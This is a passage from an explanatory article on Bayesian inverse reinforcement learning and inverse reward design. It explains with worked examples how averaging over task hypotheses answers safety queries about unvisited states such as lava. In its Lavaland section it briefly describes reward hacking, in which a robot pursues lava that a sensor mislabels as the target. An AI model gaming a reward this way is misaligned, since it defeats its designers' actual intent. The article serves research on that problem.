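# Answering Safety Questions with a Posterior over Possible Tasks

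## What is a safety query, and why can one best-fit task answer it wrongly?

In learning from demonstration, a person shows a machine what to do. The person flies a helicopter or drives through traffic, a log records what they did in each situation, and an algorithm infers from the log what they were trying to achieve. When the algorithm expresses that goal as a reward function, a numerical score for how desirable each situation is, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates why this is useful with a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer could write a reward by hand that gives a point for matching the speed of the traffic, but that leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and every such addition needs more tuning. The designer could instead infer the reward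 from existing recordings of real drivers.

The recordings cover only some of the situations a machine will meet, though, and safety questions tend to come up in the others. For example, a robot might have to decide whether it is allowed to drive over a kind of ground that nobody drove over in the recordings. A common practice is to choose the one account of the task that best fits the recordings and use its answer. A Bayesian system instead keeps every account that is still plausible, gives each a probability, and averages their answers using those probabilities.

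### States, policies and demonstrations

The mathematics starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent making a sequence of choices. An MDP has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Most versions add a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For a robot crossing a park, the states could be the squares of a map, the actions the four compass directions, and the reward a bonus at the far gate and a small penalty for each step.

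A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, either deterministically or with fixed probabilities. Its value is the expected total discounted reward from following it, and a policy with the highest possible value is optimal. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A demonstration is a trajectory from the person whose wishes the machine is supposed to learn, and an unvisited state is one that appears in no demonstration.

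Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, rather than a policy from rewards, and the problem rarely has a single solution. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their expert moves among four states and keeps returning to s1, where its usual action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The high reward could be at s1, or it could be at s2 or s3 with s1 only a way to get there, and the behaviour would look the same. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), who apply the method to medical data in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that infinitely many rewards would make a given set of demonstrations optimal.

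Each candidate, called a *task hypothesis*, is one account of what the demonstrator wants, written as a reward function, a logical rule or a set of constraints.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayes' rule turns a list of hypotheses and some data into probabilities. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards, and it is proportional to the product of the other two:

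$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(\text{data} \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* gives the example of a test for a cancer that 0.8% of people have. The test is positive for 98% of people with the cancer and 3% of people without it. For a patient who tests positive, the prior times the likelihood is 0.008 × 0.98 = 0.0078 for cancer and 0.992 × 0.03 = 0.0298 for no cancer. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives a posterior probability of cancer of 0.21. The most probable hypothesis is still that the patient does not have cancer, but a doctor who considered only that hypothesis would send every such patient home, including the 21% who do.

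When the evidence is demonstrations instead of a blood test, the likelihood is the probability that a person who wanted h would have behaved as recorded in the log. Computing it requires a model of how people act on what they want, which is a separate subject.

The *best-fit hypothesis*, or point estimate, is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, or the highest likelihood if we ignore the prior. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the standard objection that a single reward function cannot represent how uncertain an inference from a finite set of demonstrations is.

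### What one can ask, and how the averaging works

A *safety query* is a question about whether a state, an action, a trajectory or a policy would be acceptable under the true task, which the machine does not know. The simplest kind concerns one state. To find the probability that state s is off limits, take every hypothesis, check whether it forbids s, and add up the posterior probabilities of those that do:

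$$P(s \text{ forbidden} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{data}) \times \mathbf{1}[h \text{ forbids } s]$$

The last factor is 1 if h forbids s and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this marginalising over the hypotheses. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used the same sum to model how people extend a concept from a few examples, with "this number belongs to the concept" in place of "this state is forbidden".

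A query can also concern a whole trajectory. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) defines a task specification as a set of traces, or recorded runs, so "avoid lava" is the set of all runs that never enter a lava tile. Under each hypothesis, a planned route then either violates the task or doesn't, so the same sum over hypotheses still works.

Policies need a little more care, because chance decides which trajectory a policy produces and because rewards come in degrees. Ramachandran and Amir define the loss of a policy under a given reward as the gap between its value and that of the best policy for that reward. The query is then the probability that the loss exceeds a set amount, and every hypothesis under which it does gets a 1. Measuring the gap in value is better than counting the states in which the policy departs from the demonstrator's. Arora and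 Doshi observe that two policies can differ in a single state and the whole task can depend on that state.

The posterior over tasks is for hazards that nobody thought to list. If someone already knows a hazard, they can write it down as a safety property. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) does this for robots. It learns the task and the demonstrator's preferences from demonstrations, and uses a hand-written safety property to rule out any learned model that would accept a run violating it.

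### Dirt, grass and lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target over terrain where she expects dirt paths and grass lawns. She rewards it for arriving quickly and for avoiding grass where it can. When the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered, her reward gives the lava an arbitrary score, and the robot may well drive in. None of her tests included lava, so a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour, and the tests could not have shown her which reward she had written.

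Alice writes her wishes down, but the same thing happens when the evidence is behaviour. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose people cross a park of dirt and grass that has no lava. They walk on the dirt and go around the grass, even where cutting across would be shorter. There are four hypotheses about what they want.

| Task hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Lava |
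|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: avoid grass | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.444 | permitted |
| B: avoid grass and lava | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.267 | forbidden |
| C: stay on dirt | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.178 | forbidden |
| D: any terrain | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.111 | permitted |

The likelihood under A, B and C is 0.8 rather than 1 because people are sometimes careless. Under D it is 0.1 because someone who does not mind grass has little reason to take the long way round. The four products of prior and likelihood add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives the posteriors.

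The best-fit hypothesis is A, which permits lava, so a system that keeps only A will answer "may I enter?" with yes. Summing over all four hypotheses gives a probability of 0.267 + 0.178 = 0.444 that lava is forbidden. (The posterior of A is also 0.444, by coincidence.) Lava is still more likely to be permitted, with probability 0.556, so A gives the more probable answer, but a system that keeps only A treats a 44% chance that lava is forbidden as zero. Whether 44% is enough to keep the robot out depends on how bad a mistake would be, and rules for making that decision are a separate matter.

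With other probabilities, even the yes-or-no answer from the best single hypothesis can be more likely wrong than right. *Bayesian Learning* gives an example with three hypotheses whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable one classifies a new case as positive and the other two classify it as negative, so the positive answer has a 0.4 probability of being right.

Before anyone walked through the park, the probability that lava is forbidden was 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. It rose to 0.444 although nobody saw any lava. D, which permits everything, had a prior probability of 0.5. The detours are strong evidence against D, so its probability falls by 0.389, and that amount is divided among A, B and C in proportion to their prior probabilities. B and C together get half of it. People who go out of their way to avoid grass evidently care what they walk on, which makes them more likely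 to object to lava too.

The walks do not help distinguish A, B and C, however. In a park without lava, the three hypotheses predict exactly the same walks, so their posteriors keep the 5 to 3 to 2 ratio of their priors. More walks of the same kind would not change this. A second, independent batch brings the probability that lava is forbidden to 0.492, and a third brings it to 0.499. It can never exceed 0.5, because B and C together had half of the prior weight on the three hypotheses.

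So the best-fit answer about lava came from the prior. Swapping the priors of A and C, so that C has 0.25 and A has 0.10, makes C the best-fit hypothesis and changes the answer from a plain yes to a plain no, with the same walks. The marginal probability also changes, from 0.444 to 0.711, so averaging still depends on the prior, as posteriors generally do. But under both priors, averaging at least shows that the question is open. Choosing by likelihood alone would not help, because A, B and C tie at 0.8 and the choice would depend on how the code breaks ties.

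To settle the matter, we need a demonstration in a place that has lava. Suppose one person walks around the lava when going straight across would be shorter, and that detour has a likelihood of 0.8 under B and C and 0.1 under A and D. The probability that lava is forbidden then becomes 0.865. Chan and van der Schaar point out that the uncertainty in a posterior shows which parts of the state space lack demonstrations, so it can guide the collection of new ones.

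The same table can be used for other queries. The probability that grass is forbidden is 0.889, the sum of A, B and C. The best-fit hypothesis, A, also forbids grass, because the demonstrators could have crossed it and avoided it. The probability that shallow water is forbidden is 0.178, since only C forbids it. For a route through both water and lava, the probability of crossing something forbidden is 0.444, the same as for lava alone, because every hypothesis that forbids the water also forbids the lava. Getting this figure requires judging the whole route under each hypothesis before averaging. Combining 0.178 and 0.444 as if they were independent risks would wrongly give 0.543. The table can also be used to assess policies. Suppose a short cut over the lava loses 10 points under B and C and nothing under A and D. The probability of losing more than 5 points is then 0.444, but a system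 that had kept only A would expect to lose nothing.

### When a single hypothesis is enough

Keeping only one hypothesis does little harm when the data strongly favor it over the others. An experiment by Tenenbaum shows this case and the case where many hypotheses remain plausible. He told eight people that a computer program accepted certain numbers under 100, showed them one or four examples, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 other numbers. After the single example 16, people spread their ratings widely. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly all powers of two close to 1 and nearly all other numbers close to 0. A model that averaged over 5,083 hypotheses matched the ratings with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.47 for a model that kept only the maximum-likelihood hypothesis. The single-hypothesis model did well after the four powers of two, but it fit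 badly when many hypotheses were still plausible because it was too narrow, so a point estimate can be overcautious as well as reckless. This is weak evidence about safety because the experiment had only eight people playing a number game, and it measured what people expect, which may not be true.

In Tenenbaum's game, four examples were enough because they were more likely under a narrow rule than a broad one. A program that accepted all even numbers would seldom produce four powers of two in a row, so each further example favours the narrower rule. Nothing similar favours B over A in the park. There was no lava there, so the walkers could not have stepped on it whichever task they had.

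Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for planning with the single best-fit reward (MAP, for maximum a posteriori, is the hypothesis with the highest posterior) rather than with the mean of all the reward functions. They build a chain of five states with two actions. One moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the best policy chooses the rightward action in every state. Given demonstrations of this policy, planning with the mean reward still chooses the return action in the first state, even when the prior is centred on the true reward, whereas planning with the best-fit reward recovers the right policy. The mean does worse because it includes many rewards that fit the demonstrations poorly. Choi and Kim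 also show that five earlier methods, none of them presented as Bayesian, amount to finding a best-fit reward under some prior.

Ramachandran and Amir had preferred the mean, arguing that a posterior with several peaks has no single representative peak. Both papers look for one reward function to represent the whole posterior, which a safety query does not need. Marginalising averages the answers rather than the rewards, so the failure in the chain does not carry over directly, though a mild form of it does. Hypothesis D fits the walks badly but still holds 0.111 of the posterior, which lowers the probability that lava is forbidden to 0.444, from the 0.5 that A, B and C alone would give.

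According to *Bayesian Learning*, no other method that uses the same hypotheses and the same prior gets more answers right on average than the posterior-weighted vote. The choice of hypotheses matters, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their own method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or something close to it. In the park, this means the walkers' actual wishes must be among A, B, C and D.

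## How does evidence of what people want become a posterior over rewards?

The park example used made-up likelihoods of 0.8 for a walker who wants to avoid grass and 0.1 for one who doesn't care. A working system has to compute them, which requires a model of how a person with a given goal behaves. Ramachandran and Amir supplied one in 2007 as part of a method they called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses their setup, defining the problem as recovering a posterior over reward functions from a prior, a set of demonstrations and a model that links the expert's behaviour to the reward.

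### From a reward to the probability of an action

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's reward function R comes from a known prior, and that the log lists states and the action the demonstrator took in each. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward rather than exploring at random, and that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Given R, the recorded choices are then independent of each other, so the likelihood of the log is the product of the likelihoods of the single choices.

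To get the likelihood of one choice, we need to know how good each available action was. The optimal Q-value measures this:

$$Q^*(s,a;R) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s';R)$$

Here T is the transition function, γ is the discount factor and V* is the value of the best policy under R. Q* is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible from then on. A step onto a harmless square has a low Q* if every path from it is bad.

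The model then makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

A person who acts this way is a *Boltzmann-rational demonstrator*, named after the physics formula for how likely a system is to be in a state of a given energy. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. *Showing versus Doing* uses the same formula with a temperature in place of 1/β, so a demonstrator is nearly perfect at a temperature near zero and nearly random at a very high one.

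The value of β means nothing until we fix the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, which affects the formula exactly as doubling β would and leaves the best policy unchanged. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the scale by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They also point out that the product form lets the log consist of fragments, even single choices from unconnected moments, because each choice contributes its own factor.

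Other models of the demonstrator fit into the same framework. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists some of them. One gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and another assumes the person acts perfectly except for occasional slips. Swapping one model for another changes only the likelihood. Brown and Niekum cite studies in which the Boltzmann formula described human choices well, but people also err in ways it does not allow for. The discussion of misleading posteriors covers those errors.

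### One detour, worked by hand

Suppose a walker at a fork wants to reach the park gate. One route crosses two squares of lawn, and the other goes around the lawn on four squares of dirt. Each step loses the walker 1 point, there is no discounting, and the walker must finish whichever route they start, so there is only one choice to explain. Under the three hypotheses, each square of grass loses the walker an extra 0, 1 or 2 points. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one third, and β is 1. The walker takes the dirt route.

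| Extra cost per grass square | Q* across the lawn | Q* round the lawn | Likelihood of going round | Posterior after one detour | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.079 | 0.014 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.240 |
| 2 | −6 | −4 | 0.881 | 0.587 | 0.746 |

In the last row, the person loses 2 extra points for each grass square, so they lose 6 points by cutting across and 4 by going round. The likelihood that they go round is therefore e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881, which means they still cut across about one time in eight. Because the priors are equal, dividing each of the three likelihoods by their sum, 1.5, gives the posterior.

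With β = 3, one detour lowers the posterior on the hypothesis that grass carries no extra penalty to 0.002, because such a reliable person would almost never take the long way for no reason. With β = 0.1, the three posteriors are 0.300, 0.333 and 0.367, close to the prior. A system that assumes careless demonstrators therefore needs many more demonstrations to reach the same conclusion.

The detour is evidence only because of the denominator. Q* for going round is −4 under all three hypotheses, so the numerator alone can't distinguish between them. The evidence comes from comparing the route the walker took with the one the walker didn't take. Bajgar and colleagues keep the denominator explicit. Ramachandran and Amir include it in a normalising constant, which they drop when proving that their sampling algorithm is fast, leaving only the sum of the Q-values. In the park, that simplification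 would discard all the evidence about grass.

A detour is good evidence that the penalty for walking on grass is at least some amount, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Under a fourth hypothesis, each grass square carries an extra penalty of 20 points, and the walker goes round with a probability of practically 1. That probability is 0.881 when the penalty is 2, so a single detour barely separates the two hypotheses. Ten detours in a row favour the 20-point hypothesis by about 3.6 to 1, because a walker with a 2-point penalty should have cut across once or twice by then. With β = 3, ten detours favour it by only 1.02 to 1. So if a robot has to know whether grass is a nuisance or a disaster, its conclusion from such walks depends mostly on how reliable it takes people to be, and on its prior.

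The arithmetic is easy here because the example has one choice and three hypotheses. In a larger problem, computing the Q-values for each candidate reward means solving a planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues note that a system may have to do this thousands of times, which is why most systems approximate the posterior.

### What a demonstration reveals about places nobody went

In the example, no walker stepped on the lawn, so every grass square is an unvisited state. The probability that grass carries an extra 2-point penalty still rose from 0.333 to 0.587 after one detour. The walker could have taken a shorter path across the lawn, and the reward of a grass square enters the likelihood through the Q-value of the action the walker did not take.

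Not visiting a place is evidence that it is bad only if the person gave something up to stay away, such as a better route that ran through it. Otherwise, it only suggests that the place isn't very attractive. Suppose a walker passes a kiosk that is ten steps off the path. Visiting it would have taken 20 extra steps, so at one point per step, the kiosk is probably worth less than 20 points to them. They would almost certainly have passed it whether it was worth 10 points, 0, or minus 50, so the log barely helps answer a safety query about the kiosk, however many people walk past.

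Some states have no influence on any recorded choice, for example a second lawn behind a locked gate. Whether the log bears on that lawn depends on how the hypotheses are built. If the prior draws the reward of each square independently, as most of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir consider do, the detours leave the second lawn exactly where it was, at one third for each cost. Brown and Niekum instead write the reward of a state as

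$$R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$$

where φ(s) lists the features of the state (such as whether it is grass) and w holds one weight per feature. Both lawns then share the same weight, and the 0.587 applies to the second lawn as well. The learner has to trust its features for this. If the second lawn is a newly seeded one that the gardeners want nobody to step on, and no feature marks it as such, the system will transfer the wrong cost with full confidence.

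Lava had neither kind of support in the first section's example. Its probability of being forbidden rose only because the hypotheses that forbade lava also forbade grass.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two simulated demonstrators: one that had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and one that looked ahead a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the problem's full horizon. Their method came closer to the true rewards, and lost less value when acting on them, than the earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell, which returns a single reward. On a problem with 16 states, the rewards drawn from the posterior were spread much like the set of rewards that would have produced the same behaviour. This comparison tests the whole posterior, which a safety query uses. They made it only for small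 problems, and no people were involved.

### A written reward as evidence

Most designers write a reward down instead of demonstrating the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should treat this reward as an observation of what the designer wants, and they called the problem of inferring the intended reward *inverse reward design*. The idea resembles the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. The meaning of a reward likewise depends on what else the designer could have written and on the environment she had in mind.

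The setup has a true reward with weights w*, a training environment M̃, and a *proxy reward* with weights w̃, which is what the designer actually wrote. The designer expects the robot to act approximately optimally for the proxy in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is likely to write a proxy to the extent that the resulting behaviour scores well on the true reward:

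$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the robot's runs when it follows the proxy in the training environment: so many steps, so many squares of grass. The exponent is the average true reward of those runs, times β. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the designer choosing among rewards as the walker chose among routes, and β now measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns it around:

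$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The denominator Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer might have written instead.

Alice's training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero, as it would be for any other proxy. The lava weight in w is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, and drops out. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot disregards whatever score Alice's reward gave lava and no longer treats it as evidence of her view, but it does not learn that lava is bad.

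Computing Z̃(w) is hard, because each alternative proxy requires its own planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the runs that are possible in the training environment, which makes the posterior

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\left[\frac{\exp\!\left(w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\int_{\xi} \exp\!\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi}\right]^{\beta}$$

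where ξ ranges over the possible runs. The bracket is the likelihood of one demonstration with feature counts φ̃, and raising it to the power β is the same as having seen β such demonstrations. So the robot works out what it would do in the training environment under Alice's reward, pretends that Alice had shown it this behaviour β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better it thinks Alice is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations it imagines.

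Suppose Alice writes a reward that subtracts an extra 10 points for each grass square. In the park, a robot following it would go round the lawn almost every time. With β = 2, the robot simulates two detours, which gives the posterior over the three costs in the last column of the walker's table: 0.014, 0.240 and 0.746. If she had written 100 instead of 10, the simulated detours and the posterior would have been the same. The number she writes affects the posterior only through the behaviour it produces in the environment she wrote it for.

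### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world they call Lavaland, with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They generated maps in which neighbouring squares tend to have the same terrain, and measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered at least one lava square.

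Two versions give the robot features that identify the terrain. In one, a separate feature for lava is always off during training. In the other, two sensors agree on every square in training but disagree in the test, where one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may then steer towards lava because it looks like the goal. This is a small model of reward hacking, where an agent collects the reward without doing what the designer meant.

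The remaining two versions drop the convenient features. Each terrain type produces its own random pattern of 50 numbers, and nothing in the design refers to lava. Alice intends a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the "raw observations" version, the experimenters fit a linear function to these rewards on 1,000 sampled squares of the three known terrains. In the "classifier features" version, they train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assign the rewards to the labels.

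In each version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that takes the written reward literally with robots that compute the posterior and plan for the worst of several rewards drawn from it. Their plots show that the robots with a posterior enter lava less often than the literal one when they have a lava feature, and are misled by the conflicting sensors less often, though the text gives no percentages. With raw observations, they still avoid lava about as well as they do with terrain features. Lava's 50 numbers differ from those of the known terrains, and many weight vectors that match on dirt, grass and target differ on lava. At least one of the sampled rewards usually penalises lava, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it.

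Every method gave worse results with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier has only three labels and must give lava one of them. If it labels one lava square in twenty as target, for example, a map with ten lava squares has a 40% chance of containing at least one false target, which is enough to attract the robot. The posterior helps less here because the robot computes it after classification, when the label has replaced the unusual pattern of numbers that could have revealed a new terrain. The inference then has to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that reproduces behaviour planned on the labels, and also find where that reward is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the poorer result to this double task.

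The experiment shows that the inference can work under favorable conditions. The designer is simulated, the rewards are linear, and the team chose its planning method through a preliminary comparison on the two versions with terrain features, so the results on those versions probably overstate its performance a little. The posterior also treats all new terrain alike. Under a prior that is symmetric about zero, the worst of ten sampled weights for an unknown terrain is negative in all but one case in 1,024, whether the terrain is lava or, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own example, a giant pot of gold. They expected that the robot would have to ask the designer questions, and later work took that approach.

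### What later work changed

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that a single written reward shows only which behaviour the designer considers best. In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalises only price, and the assistant chooses a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. Inverse reward design correctly infers that the $7 flight was the best one available, but this doesn't show how she feels about flying overnight.

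Their remedy is to ask her to choose from small sets of rewards, picked to make her answer as informative as possible. For example, a question might offer two rewards that both ignore layovers, one of which would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she wants, but choosing the second reward reveals that she minds overnight flights by more than the $2 difference in price. Asking for the best of ten rewards allows only ten possible answers, whereas a series of pairwise questions can establish a complete ranking, one of 3,628,800 possible. In tests with 20 questions each, on simulated flights and on a 10 × 10 grid, small questions led to less regret (value lost compared with the best possible policy) in new environments than the 2017 method did, after as few as five questions. Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers with the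 same formula that the inference assumes, so the result shows how much information the questions can carry, but not whether people would answer them this way.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, did test people. They let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them, and treat each as an independent observation of the same true reward. The likelihoods multiply, as they do for separate walks in the park:

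$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

In two user studies, a grid world with 30 participants and a motion-planning task for a robot arm, writing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average than writing a joint one. It also led to 69.8% less regret in environments that the participants had not seen. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, the researchers showed the grid-world participants the behaviour that a known reward produces and asked them to write a reward that reproduces it, so the participants were not expressing their own wishes. The robot then plans with the average of the posterior, which discards the uncertainty that made the 2017 robot avoid lava.

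Neither method helps if none of the training environments contains the hazard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by searching for environments in which the current reward would lead to high regret and asking the designer for a new reward there. The search can find a hazard such as lava only if someone has included it in the distribution of environments, and it may still miss it. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, moves the questions to deployment. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch, and carries the updated posterior over to the next, while a cautious planner limits the damage in the meantime. He reports that the agent adapts quickly to unfamiliar features, but this is a single-author preprint that uses small grid worlds, so it is weaker evidence than the user studies.

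### Where the prior comes from

Until Alice answers such a question, the lava weight keeps its prior distribution, so the prior determines how the robot treats lava. Arora and Doshi list sensitivity to prior knowledge among the main difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, but many papers say little about it. Brown and Niekum, for example, use a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

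Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors over rewards. Someone with no prior knowledge can use a uniform distribution between the lowest and highest possible rewards. If most states should have a reward near zero, a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution centred there is better. For planning problems with a few goals and many indifferent states, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. Their formula is symmetric, though, so it implies as many goals as indifferent states, and a lopsided one would fit their description better. All of these priors treat the rewards of different states as independent. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, instead links the rewards of neighbouring states. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on simulated adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon and a small change, such as whether a door is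 locked, often makes no difference to the reward. It recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

None of these priors contains the knowledge that lava burns. A newer approach takes such knowledge from a model trained on large amounts of human text and images. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, do this for a robot arm that carries one object past others on a table. They asked ChatGPT 5 to list objects found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, which gave 338 categories, and then to rate every pair of objects, about 60,000 in all, from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or electrocution. The ratings form the prior. The likelihood comes from seven videos, each between 30 seconds and two minutes long, of a person moving objects safely around other objects. A small network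 learns from them what distances people keep, and the two combine as

$$v(d, \text{objects}) = P(\text{distance} < d \mid \text{safe}, \text{objects}) \times P(\text{safe} \mid \text{objects})$$

The first factor is the share of safe handling that happened closer than d. If people never brought a cup within 20 centimetres of a laptop, this share is zero when d is 10 centimetres.

Bayes' rule would also require dividing by how often such distances occur, safe or not. Estimating this frequency would take recordings of unsafe behaviour, which Chen and colleagues did not want to collect. They drop the term, assuming it does not depend on which objects are involved. As a result, the score can rank situations by risk, but it is not a calibrated probability, and they say its absolute value has no physical meaning.

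A prior of exactly zero also caused trouble. If the language model rates a pair as completely unsafe, the product is zero at any distance, whatever the videos show. Any Bayesian system has this problem, because evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore soften the prior as the objects move apart. A prior of zero becomes 0.05 at 10 centimetres, 0.39 at one metre and 0.63 at two metres.

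Chen and colleagues showed 17 people five videos each of a cup moving through a shelf scene and a kitchen scene. In both scenes, their method agreed with the participants on which movement was the most risky and which the least. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3, asked directly, were often wrong or inconsistent, but they saw only the first and last frame of each video, while the method used the first ten and the last ten. The test also covered only two scenes, which is very few. In a test with a real arm, 14 people rated the riskiness of the movements in 16 experiments. A conventional planner that used the risk scores received one of the two best grades in 196 of 224 ratings, compared with 191 for a person steering the arm and about 30 for each of two learned control policies. These results support the system as a whole but don't show how much of its success is due to the prior.

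The result also differs from the posterior in the park because it gives a score for each pair of objects at each distance, with no task hypotheses behind the scores. Unlike a posterior over hypotheses, these separate scores can't represent the possibility that the system is wrong about liquids near electronics in general, and so wrong about both the laptop and the keyboard. That possibility matters for a query about a route that passes both.

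One could instead use a language model to set the prior over hypotheses. Suppose that in the first section's park example a language model lowers the prior of the hypothesis that people mind grass but not lava from 0.25 to 0.02, and moves the other 0.23 to the two hypotheses that forbid lava. The same walks then give a probability of 0.853 that lava is forbidden, up from 0.444. But if the model were mistaken about lava, the walks could not correct it. Chen and colleagues similarly say that the videos align the scores with human habits for the objects at hand, while the prior accounts for most of the generalisation to other objects. They caution that the prior does not necessarily match human judgement.

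## What changes when the task is a rule instead of a reward?

The rewards in the previous sections score one state at a time, which doesn't suit some tasks. A reward for a finished dinner table cannot express that the plate must go down before the bowl, because the finished table looks the same either way. For the rule "never enter lava", a reward can penalise lava squares, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. Both rules are easier to state as the task specifications from the first section, which a whole run either satisfies or violates.

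A designer who knows the task can also add the missing memory to the state, for example a flag that records whether the plate is down. But a system that is still inferring the task has not yet determined which parts of the past matter, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* points out that putting the whole history into the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run.

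### Two ways to write a rule down

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977, combines propositions with operators for time. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on lava". G p means that p holds at every step, F p means that p holds at some step, and p U q means that p holds until q does. With ¬ for "not", "never enter lava" is written G ¬lava, and "plate before bowl" is written ¬bowl U plate, which means that the bowl stays off the table until the plate is on it.

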